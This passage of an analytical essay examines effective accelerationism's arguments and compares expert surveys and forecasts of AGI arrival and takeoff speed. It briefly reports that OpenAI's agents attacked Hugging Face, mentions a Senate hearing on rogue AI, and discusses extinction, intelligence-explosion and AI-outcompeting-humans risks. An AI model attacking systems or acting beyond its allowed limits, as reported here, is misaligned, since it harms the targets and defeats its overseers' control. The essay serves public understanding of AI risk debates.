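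England did try to compare different futures, but his results don't show that the biggest consumer of energy is the most likely to win. In 2013 he worked out the least entropy that anything must produce to copy itself at a given rate. This is only a minimum, so a fast-growing bacterium has to release some heat, but releasing more heat won't make it grow. He later proposed that matter sometimes drifts into arrangements that are unusually good at absorbing energy, but the outcome also depends on how easily matter can reach each arrangement. The critic in Truthdig adds that England's theory is still highly speculative and that England didn't extend it to companies or capitalism, as Verdon did.

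Verdon likes to describe life as a sort of fire. An actual fire consumes free energy, gives off heat and spreads quickly without becoming intelligent, so the physics alone does little to show that intelligence will develop. The founders also assume, without offering evidence, that minds become conscious once they are large and complex enough, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out in competition. Their goal depends on these assumptions, because they want to fill the universe with consciousness and not just machinery.

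### Fisher's theorem and the case against control

Fisher's theorem is easier to defend. Suppose half the firms in an economy stay the same size each year and the other half, equally large at the start, grow by 20%. Average growth is 10%. A year later the growing firms make up about 55% of the economy, so average growth has risen to 10.9%. If half the firms instead shrink by 10% and half grow by 30%, the average again starts at 10% but rises to 13.6%, so doubling the gap between the two growth rates quadruples the increase in average growth.

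But the theorem applies only if a successful firm keeps the traits that made it successful or passes them on, and a firm that merely got lucky has no such traits. The theorem also covers only the change that selection causes, which a shift in the environment can undo. And "fitness" means growth or reproduction, whether or not anyone benefits, so a company that grows by selling something addictive counts as very fit.

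For AI, the most important condition for selection to work is that some of the population survives each mistake. When one airline buys a bad aircraft, other airlines learn from it. Many rationalists fear an AI mistake that kills everyone, which would leave no one to learn from it, however varied the population had been.

The case against central control is stronger. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could gather all the knowledge scattered through an economy. Verdon adds an analogy from his work on quantum computers, where engineers spread fragile quantum information over many parts so that damage to one part doesn't destroy it. He wants society to spread control over AI in the same way. His example of the danger of concentrated control was OpenAI, where a few board members had just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and in Verdon's view nearly destroyed the company.

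That is a good reason not to put a few people in charge of AI, but a much weaker reason to oppose regulation in general, since a safety standard can apply to every company without deciding which of them survives. Verdon himself wants at least one general rule. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that whoever deploys an AI system is, or should be, liable for what it does. He argued that customers would then refuse to buy unreliable AI, and independent auditors would appear to meet the demand for proof of reliability.

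This is closer to the safety camp than e/acc's slogans suggest. Fridman then read Verdon a list of recommendations by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which included liability. Verdon objected to their recommendation that companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, because he thought the figure was arbitrary. According to The New Atlantis, bayeslord has also complained about people who think e/acc opposes work on alignment.

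But liability works badly for the largest harms. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even in a lesser disaster, a company worth $100 billion can lose only about $100 billion in court, even if it caused a hundred times that much damage.

### Can physics give anyone a duty?

The founders say that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". Truthdig's critic calls this an elementary fallacy because it treats what happens as what ought to happen. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the same point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer and instead explains how the nutrients in her body will feed new life.

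When Fridman asked whether people should be wary of reducing civilisation to an equation, Verdon replied that you can believe in gravity or not, but you still have to obey it. He said he was only pointing out what is true and trying to chart a path from there. But the comparison helps his critics, because gravity pulls everything down and people still build stairs and aeroplanes to go up.

Verdon also defends energy use as a measure of progress. E/acc aims to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy available to a planet, a star or a galaxy. He thinks effective altruists can go wrong by trying to maximise happiness, because people can feel good while scrolling through videos all day, whereas energy is objective and hard to game. Yet a city could easily raise its energy use by replacing its LED lamps with filament bulbs. This would count as progress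 by Verdon's measure, even though the city would be using several times the electricity for the same light.

He has better reasons that don't depend on physics. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said, as longtermists do, that a larger civilisation could support more people and that we have a responsibility to those future people. But if the case depends on future people, extinction matters far more than delay, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom showed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad on average as a delay of ten million years. On those assumptions, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than one in a hundred million.

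So a person who shares Verdon's hopes for the distant future has reason to hurry only if a pause would do almost nothing for safety or would itself be dangerous. Verdon believes it would be dangerous because he expects it to concentrate power. Whether he is right is a disputed factual question that can't be settled with thermodynamics.

### Why help something inevitable?

The e/acc manifesto that Studio Dirt discusses treats the growth of technology and markets as guaranteed, yet the movement exists to speed it up. If growth is guaranteed, it doesn't need a movement, and "decels", the accelerationists' name for people who want to slow it down, can do no harm.

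Verdon answers that the universe favours growth on average, but particular civilisations can stagnate or die. He also thinks beliefs about the future can help bring it about, which he calls "hyperstition". In his view, pessimists make a bad future more likely, so he set out to spread optimism.

This removes the contradiction but concedes a lot. If beliefs can change the outcome, people could choose to be careful. A tendency that works over billions of years also has little bearing on whether a government should delay a particular AI system until 2035.

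Verdon sometimes describes the choice as joining the acceleration or going back to live in the forest. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, a Techdirt essay reposted by Pam (2025), attacks this "accelerate or die" choice. When Fridman asked about a middle ground, Verdon said that the market would be cautious, because companies and customers won't pay for things that harm them. His answer implies that some caution is compatible with growth, a possibility that the choice between acceleration and the forest leaves out.

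### Land, Andreessen and Buterin

People often attribute Verdon's ideas to accelerationists in general, but several other writers use the word, or a version of it, for quite different views.

In his 1994 essay *Meltdown*, the British philosopher Nick Land wrote about a "technocapital singularity". He portrayed capitalism as a runaway machine process that had begun around the Renaissance and was dissolving human society. The e/acc founders credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they are far more optimistic about it than he was, which irritates some people who knew the earlier accelerationist movement. In *Effective Accelerationism*, XG (2023) dismissed e/acc as a rebranding of the old faith in markets. Land also had left-wing successors, who hoped to turn technology against capitalism. A critic in e-flux (2025) thinks accelerationism failed to last because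 it mostly replaced the fear of technology with a love of it.

Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. He expects people to extend themselves with AI and thinks that other minds will have no biological basis. He dislikes the term AGI because it takes human intelligence as the standard, when the human mind may be one of a great many possible kinds of mind.

Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is much more conventional. He names Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and borrows Land's picture of a technocapital machine, but he treats AI as a tool that solves problems and makes people more capable, whereas Verdon looks forward to minds that replace the human form. In an earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

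Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc in *My Techno-Optimism* in November 2023. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. He wants people to develop protective technologies, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, faster than those that make attacks easier. He thinks superintelligent AI is unlike earlier technologies and might kill everyone. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

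Verdon accepts d/acc as one of the "forks" (programmers' term for modified copies of someone else's software) that e/acc encourages. He described it as an attempt at a middle ground with effective altruism and AI safety. That description understates the disagreement, because a plan for switching off most of the world's AI computing is very far from e/acc's founding notes.

### Do they expect a fast takeoff?

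None of the four has published anything like the forecasts behind AI 2027.

| | Speed of the change | Date for advanced AI | Danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | A runaway that has lasted for centuries | None in *Meltdown* | People lose control to machines |
| Verdon | Steady exponential growth | None in the notes or the Fridman interview | Mainly that a few people will control it |
| Andreessen | An upward spiral with no timetable | None in the manifesto | AI won't destroy the world and may save it |
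| Buterin | Perhaps three years from AGI to superintelligence | In 2025 he thought AGI within three years was plausible | Serious enough to justify an emergency brake |

Buterin comes closest to making a forecast and is also the most worried. The three years he describes from AGI to superintelligence fall between a fast and a slow takeoff under the definitions used here.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon said, "I don't know if I believe in fast takeoff." He added that he didn't expect a "hyperbolic singularity" and that progress was "just one big exponential". More people, money and intelligence go into AI research as it succeeds, and the returns compound.

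In hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises in proportion to size, so the total reaches infinity on a definite date, as the time horizon does on AI 2027's superexponential curve. This table compares it with exponential growth, starting both at a size of 1 and a growth rate of 10% a year:

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

Verdon thinks physical limits, including the speed of light, rule out the last column. He is surely right that nothing real becomes infinite, but a fast takeoff doesn't require infinite growth. An exponential that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which most people would call sudden. Verdon didn't give a doubling time, so his answer rules out only the most extreme version of the intelligence explosion, and a rapid one remains possible.

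He also said that many people on the other side expect AI to work out how to build microscopic robots soon after it reaches human level. He had spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter and found it much harder than they think. An AI needs a great many samples, either from nature or from an accurate simulation, and gathering them takes a lot of energy and computing power.

This supports the view that contact with the physical world will slow AI down. It is good evidence against an AI mastering chemistry over a weekend, but not against one rapidly improving its own software in a data centre, where experiments run on computers. Verdon was also speaking in 2023, well before METR found signs that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

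E/acc is less like Good or Vinge than the phrase "technocapital singularity" suggests. An intelligence explosion happens inside AI research, so forecasters can look for it by measuring how quickly research speeds up. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes the technocapital singularity as the "asymptotic limit" of a process that includes biological evolution and the whole economy. Such a process gets ever closer to its limit without arriving at a particular moment. Verdon and bayeslord didn't describe any event by which people could recognise the singularity, so the idea makes no prediction about a date that could prove right or wrong.

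Some critics nevertheless attribute short timelines to e/acc. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White argues that e/acc and effective altruism both put a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's old impulses, and she accuses both of assuming that an extremely powerful AGI is "just around the corner". This has some basis, since an e/acc post that Fridman read aloud lists AGI among the movement's four goals and calls it the greatest force multiplier in history. But wanting to build AGI soon is different from predicting that it will arrive soon, and the post's goals also include interstellar travel.

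### What should people be afraid of?

Truthdig reports that Verdon has put the risk of catastrophe from AI at or near zero. But when Fridman asked for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI kills all or most people, Verdon refused to give one. He said that small uncertainties soon become large ones because the world is chaotic, and that anyone who could calculate such a probability would be rich from trading shares. He also said that evolution has made people dwell on frightening futures.

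These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the future is too chaotic for anyone to say that doom is likely, Verdon can't say that it is almost impossible either. He still seems confident about the long run, since he told Fridman that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically". He also compares probabilities when it suits his argument. He thinks a few companies and a government are much more likely to monopolise AI and use it to rule everyone else than AI is to turn on people by itself.

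Rationalists are more willing to give numbers, and their fear of AI doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira, who largely agrees with Yudkowsky, puts the chance of doom at 50% but the chance of "foom", the sudden jump, at only 10%. If every foom ended in disaster, that would still account for only a fifth of the doom he expects, so most of his worry would remain even if Verdon's doubts about fast takeoff were entirely justified.

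Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, but Verdon's plan for safety depends on a gradual takeoff. He wants many companies and open-source programmers to have AI of similar ability, so that none can dominate the rest. That could work if a rival a few months behind is only slightly weaker. In AI 2027, the leading company eventually makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. An open-source project three months behind would then be thirteen years behind at the ordinary pace of progress, and too weak to restrain the leader.

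Even when rivals are evenly matched, attack may be easier than defence. A thousand well-behaved AIs may be unable to stop one that helps somebody release a virus, so Buterin wants people to build the defences first.

Fridman also put to Verdon the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI development is an evolutionary process that will favour AI over people. Verdon replied that markets could tame AI much as people turned wolves into dogs, since companies only keep running the systems that customers find useful. Customers do exert that kind of pressure today, but it would weaken if AI-run companies traded mainly with one another. Verdon added that it wasn't clear that AI alone would beat people and AI working together. But the founding notes predict that higher forms of intelligence will prevail because they adapt better, and give no reason why people should remain part of the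 winning combination.

Outside AI, the two camps have a lot in common. Truthdig quotes an exchange in which someone asked whether there was an e/acc for everything except a few technologies, such as nuclear and biological weapons. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the usual word for such a person was "doomer".

### How much influence does e/acc have?

E/acc has no formal organisation, as Verdon pointed out to Fridman, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the technology industry. The evidence linking particular people to it varies. Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile. The New Atlantis lists Jim O'Neill, a science investor, among the people who noticed the movement, some of whom also used the label. The venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, interviewed Verdon for his podcast and, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc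 Movement*, calls e/acc "an important movement that resonates with us", which shows sympathy but not membership.

Some of these people or their colleagues gained influence after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. O'Neill became deputy secretary of health, a job with little bearing on AI. Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, became a White House adviser on AI. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Verdon had criticised for threatening open-source developers. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

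An accelerationist would welcome all of this, but so would a company that wants less paperwork or an official who worries about China, even if they don't share e/acc's beliefs about thermodynamics. Agreement with e/acc on policy is therefore poor evidence that someone belongs to the movement.

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Lonsdale, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that began with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who want strict AI laws. Andreessen and Lonsdale have documented ties to e/acc. OpenAI, by contrast, has had a safety team and has asked Congress for regulation, so the donors agree about a set of laws but may not agree about the future of intelligence. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

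Accelerationists haven't always got their way in Washington either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. In September 2026 Hawley, a Republican, chaired the hearing on rogue AI at which Kokotajlo testified.

By then AI companies were asking for limits themselves. Verdon had already warned in 2023 that leading companies would help write heavy regulations to shut out their competitors. Amodei's "speed limits" are open to that suspicion, since Anthropic is one of the leaders and slower progress could protect its position. Whether they would protect it depends on the details, because a limit that applied only to the largest training runs would restrict Anthropic before it restricted a start-up.

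Accelerationists have a harder time explaining why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. Verdon had predicted that competition and liability would produce reliable AI, and OpenAI had plenty of competitors and strong commercial reasons to avoid the embarrassment. One failure doesn't refute him, because markets often improve products after an accident. But that takes time, and how much time they will have depends on the speed of takeoff.

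## What do mainstream experts forecast, and why do their dates differ?

In recent surveys, the typical AI researcher or professional forecaster expects human-level AI in the 2040s or around 2050. The AI Futures Project expects that an AI company will be able to replace its entire research staff with AI in 2027. The dates differ partly because the groups are forecasting different events under different conditions. But much of the gap is real disagreement, because it remains large when both groups forecast the same benchmark.

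### What do AI researchers expect?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey of people who publish AI research. The group's *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round was the largest, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading venues.

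The survey's main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In 2022, the 50% date was 2060.

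Grace and colleagues got the 10% figure by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, so it doesn't show how much researchers disagreed. The average would also be 10% if a tenth of researchers were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2027 and the rest thought it impossible by then.

They also asked 774 people when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. This is strange, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

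AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The 50% dates had moved to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The researchers' estimate of the time left until HLMI had fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to that round. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few employees of the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew on. The answers were also nearly two years old when they came out, and predate the releases of Anthropic's Claude Code and AI 2027.

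### What does the forecasting panel expect?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each month it asks a new set of questions to AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. It repeats some questions to see how opinions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. Its co-authors include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments made superforecasters famous, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will transform society quickly.

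LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

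The institute asked how likely most of the panel was to agree before 2100 that such an AI existed, and in what year they would agree if they did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and, if it happened, the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If one person held all the median expert's views, her overall chance of AGI by a given year would be 0.8 times her conditional chance. It would reach 50% only when the conditional chance reached 62.5%. That is halfway between her figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057.

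Even so, the panel expects AI to have a large impact before then. When the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, experts on average gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity and another 35% to agriculture or something bigger.

Looser definitions of AGI produce earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years. The poll was small, but its definition is looser than LEAP's, which requires AI to beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and managers at their jobs.

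### The AI Futures Project's newest date

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast again on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. They now use the term to mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

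They changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculated from it that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and concluded that the acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027. It looks slightly behind when compared directly with the scenario's multipliers, but those apply only to algorithms, while METR measured overall progress. If half of progress normally comes from more computing power, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

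METR's measurement is also uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's estimate that progress had become 1.9 times as fast had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, progress would have barely accelerated, so the forecasters moved their dates by at least a year on evidence that could look much weaker after another measurement.

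| Forecast | Who answered | What must happen | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,714 published AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 774 published AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | None stated | 50% by 2116 |
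| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers took part | The same two events | For tasks, as in 2023 | 50% by 2042 for tasks, 2098 for occupations |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
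| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | None reported | 47% say by late 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unsettled | Medians of about mid-2029 and mid-2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Six forecasters | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |

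### Do the experts expect a sudden takeoff?

AI Impacts separately asked how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In its version of Good's feedback loop, AI does nearly all research and development, and within five years technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast. The median answer was "even chance".

Respondents were more cautious when asked about specific periods. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI becoming vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median respondent didn't expect an intelligence explosion but thought it a serious possibility.

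In AI 2027, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes about four months. The typical surveyed researcher would probably give that less than a 10% chance. Researchers seem to have come to expect AI sooner without expecting a faster takeoff. Between 2016 and 2023, their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 14 years closer, but almost all their median answers about an intelligence explosion did not change.

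Forecasters gave a similar answer to a more technical question. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR publication from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of "effective compute" would triple by 2029. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a large software explosion would make it grow faster.

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth wave of LEAP, in late 2025, around the possibility that AI would cause an intelligence explosion by improving AI. But the questions in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* are about things an explosion might affect, such as hiring and company valuations, not its probability. For example, the median expert expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise by about 40%, to $20 million, by the end of 2030. Someone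 who expected superintelligence in 2028 would probably have given a much higher figure, but value per employee also depends on investors' hopes and companies' hiring plans.

In *Introducing LEAP*, the institute stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario close to an intelligence explosion, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. But as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out, respondents had estimated what percentage of panelists would pick each scenario, and the institute misreported those percentages as probabilities.

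The 23% shouldn't be used as the experts' probability of a fast takeoff, because experts with very different expectations can give the same answer. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would a colleague who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem because experts were asked directly for the probability that most of the panel would agree.

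For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees agreed that AI would gradually turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

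### How much does the wording matter?

Forecasts differ partly because surveys word the question differently. In an experiment, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. It asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057, while the second put it 17 years away, in 2040.

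So a change of wording moved the date by 17 years, as large as the gap between Lifland's median AGI date as of April 2026 and that of LEAP's experts. Wording shouldn't matter this much to people with a firm date in mind, so many respondents were probably forming an opinion as they answered.

The wording may also explain some of the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to think of a job that machines would take over last. Considering specific jobs first may have made respondents more aware of how much work full automation would include. AI Impacts also didn't tell them to assume that science continues undisturbed when it asked about occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

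It isn't obvious which date is the better guide. People usually quote the date for tasks, but the questions about occupations may have made respondents think harder. Those questions may also have made them think of jobs that customers would want a human to do, although they were instructed to ignore that preference.

### Do stricter definitions explain the gap?

Different definitions explain some of the gap between forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive years before machines can do every task, because it doesn't need to fix a boiler or comfort a patient. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 and AI Impacts' date of 2042 therefore conflict much less than they appear to in headlines.

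But definitions don't explain the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI dates for the project were between 14 and 21 years earlier than LEAP's, although the two groups gave their dates within weeks of each other in spring 2026. If anything, the project's definition required more skill, since its AGI had to match top experts, while LEAP's had to beat 90th-percentile professionals.

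The surveys are also hard to reconcile with each other. LEAP's AGI should be easier to reach than HLMI because it doesn't include physical work, but LEAP's experts gave a later date than the researchers in either recent AI Impacts survey. LEAP also requires a commercial product and recognition by a majority of panelists, which could add a few years. The rest of the gap probably comes from surveying different people and wording the questions differently.

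### Conditions and feedback loops

An event can be likely under a forecast's conditions but unlikely overall. Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows progress down, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. Her overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. She can truthfully write that it will probably arrive in 2027 absent a slowdown, even though she thinks it probably won't. This condition matters more now than when AI 2027 came out, because OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026.

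LEAP counts only futures in which AGI arrives this century, which makes its date earlier than it would otherwise be. Removing that condition would widen the gap with the AI Futures Project.

An assumption about feedback can matter even more. Imagine two people who agree that AGI is 20 years of research away at today's pace. One expects the pace to stay the same, so her date is 2046. The other expects AI to double the pace of research every two years. After *t* years, the total research done is

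(2 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*t*/2) − 1)

years' worth, which reaches 20 after about six years. His date is 2032. They agree about how hard AGI is to build, but their dates differ by 14 years.

The AI Futures Project's model includes this loop explicitly. AI Impacts didn't tell its respondents whether to include it, and many may have extrapolated from the progress they remembered. Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own field had come towards human level since they started working in it. At that average speed, the median field would get there in 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that respondents had given for HLMI. Respondents could therefore have arrived at their dates without assuming much feedback, though this doesn't prove that they ignored it.

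### Who has thought about it most?

Lifland and Kokotajlo forecast AI for a living and maintain a detailed model, while a researcher who answers AI Impacts' survey may be an expert on image recognition who has never tried to predict when AGI will arrive. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that nobody should treat their predictions as reliable.

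Spending more time on a question doesn't guarantee a better answer, though. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to spend years forecasting it, so the people who do spend years on it are likely to have started with earlier dates. Surveys have a milder version of this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Forecasts also vary with researchers' backgrounds. In all three AI Impacts surveys up to 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

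Superforecasters are useful here because they don't work on AI and have proven forecasting skill. But they earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and world events, where assuming slow change usually makes forecasts more accurate. Their AGI date is only three years earlier than the experts', so specialist knowledge of AI can't be the main reason LEAP's dates are late.

### The same benchmark, different forecasts

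In its eighth wave, LEAP also asked when the 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public.

The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so it had to double about 2.4 times. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was using that spring, this would take until February 2027. For it to take until the end of 2030, each doubling would have to last almost two years. Everyone was forecasting the same number, so definitions can't explain the difference between the dates.

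The experts' figures are hard to reconcile. Their median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies that the horizon was doubling every seven months. Reaching eight hours takes another 1.2 doublings, so if that doesn't happen until the end of 2030, each doubling must last more than three years. The experts may have expected progress to slow abruptly in 2027, or many of them may not have compared their two answers. It's also possible that hardly anyone gave both median answers, since the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on the other.

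In November 2026 Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark exaggerates progress. He says records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend implies. Between June and October, he says, the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to the need to score benchmarks automatically, which favours tidy tasks with clear answers.

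This is the best evidence against the AI Futures Project's newest dates, because it comes from the work that AI would have to automate. But it has an important gap, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable records, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates because of Anthropic's data. The sceptics and those who expect rapid progress are relying on data from different companies, so both could be right about the company they studied.

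### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered the most developed alternative to AI 2027 in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people will remain in control of AI and that its effects will take decades to spread. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

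They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of organisations learning to use those products. Their main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs around small motors at each machine, a change that better motors alone couldn't have brought about in a year.

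They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. American hospitals used a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked good in development, but an outside study found that it missed about two-thirds of cases. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators want proof before they trust the next system, and collecting it takes time however capable the system is.

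Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a high test score means that AI can do the corresponding job. An AI may pass the bar exam, for example, without being able to do a lawyer's daily work, which is different from answering exam questions. In their view, forecasters who extend benchmark trends are tracking only the part of a job that is easiest to measure.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than *AI as Normal Technology* implied, and that professionals such as doctors and lawyers were using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve them. They also thought an AI with the abilities of a good employee would be much easier to adopt than an electric motor, because it could learn how an organisation works, as a new employee does.

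LEAP's experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, according to Portfolio. That would be very fast adoption compared with electric motors, but more than four-fifths of working hours would still not involve generative AI.

Slow adoption is a better argument against rapid change in the whole economy than against the feedback loop in AI 2027, which runs inside one company. That company has every reason to use its own AI and needs no approval from a hospital or regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor can also be right about the loop only if something inside the company slows it down, such as experiments that need more chips or tasks that are too messy to automate. Naam's evidence about real work therefore supports their case more than the history of electricity does.

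By November 2025 the two sides agreed on enough to write a joint essay for *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong" AGI existed, that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagreed about whether strong AGI was likely soon.

### Is there still a line between the community and the mainstream?

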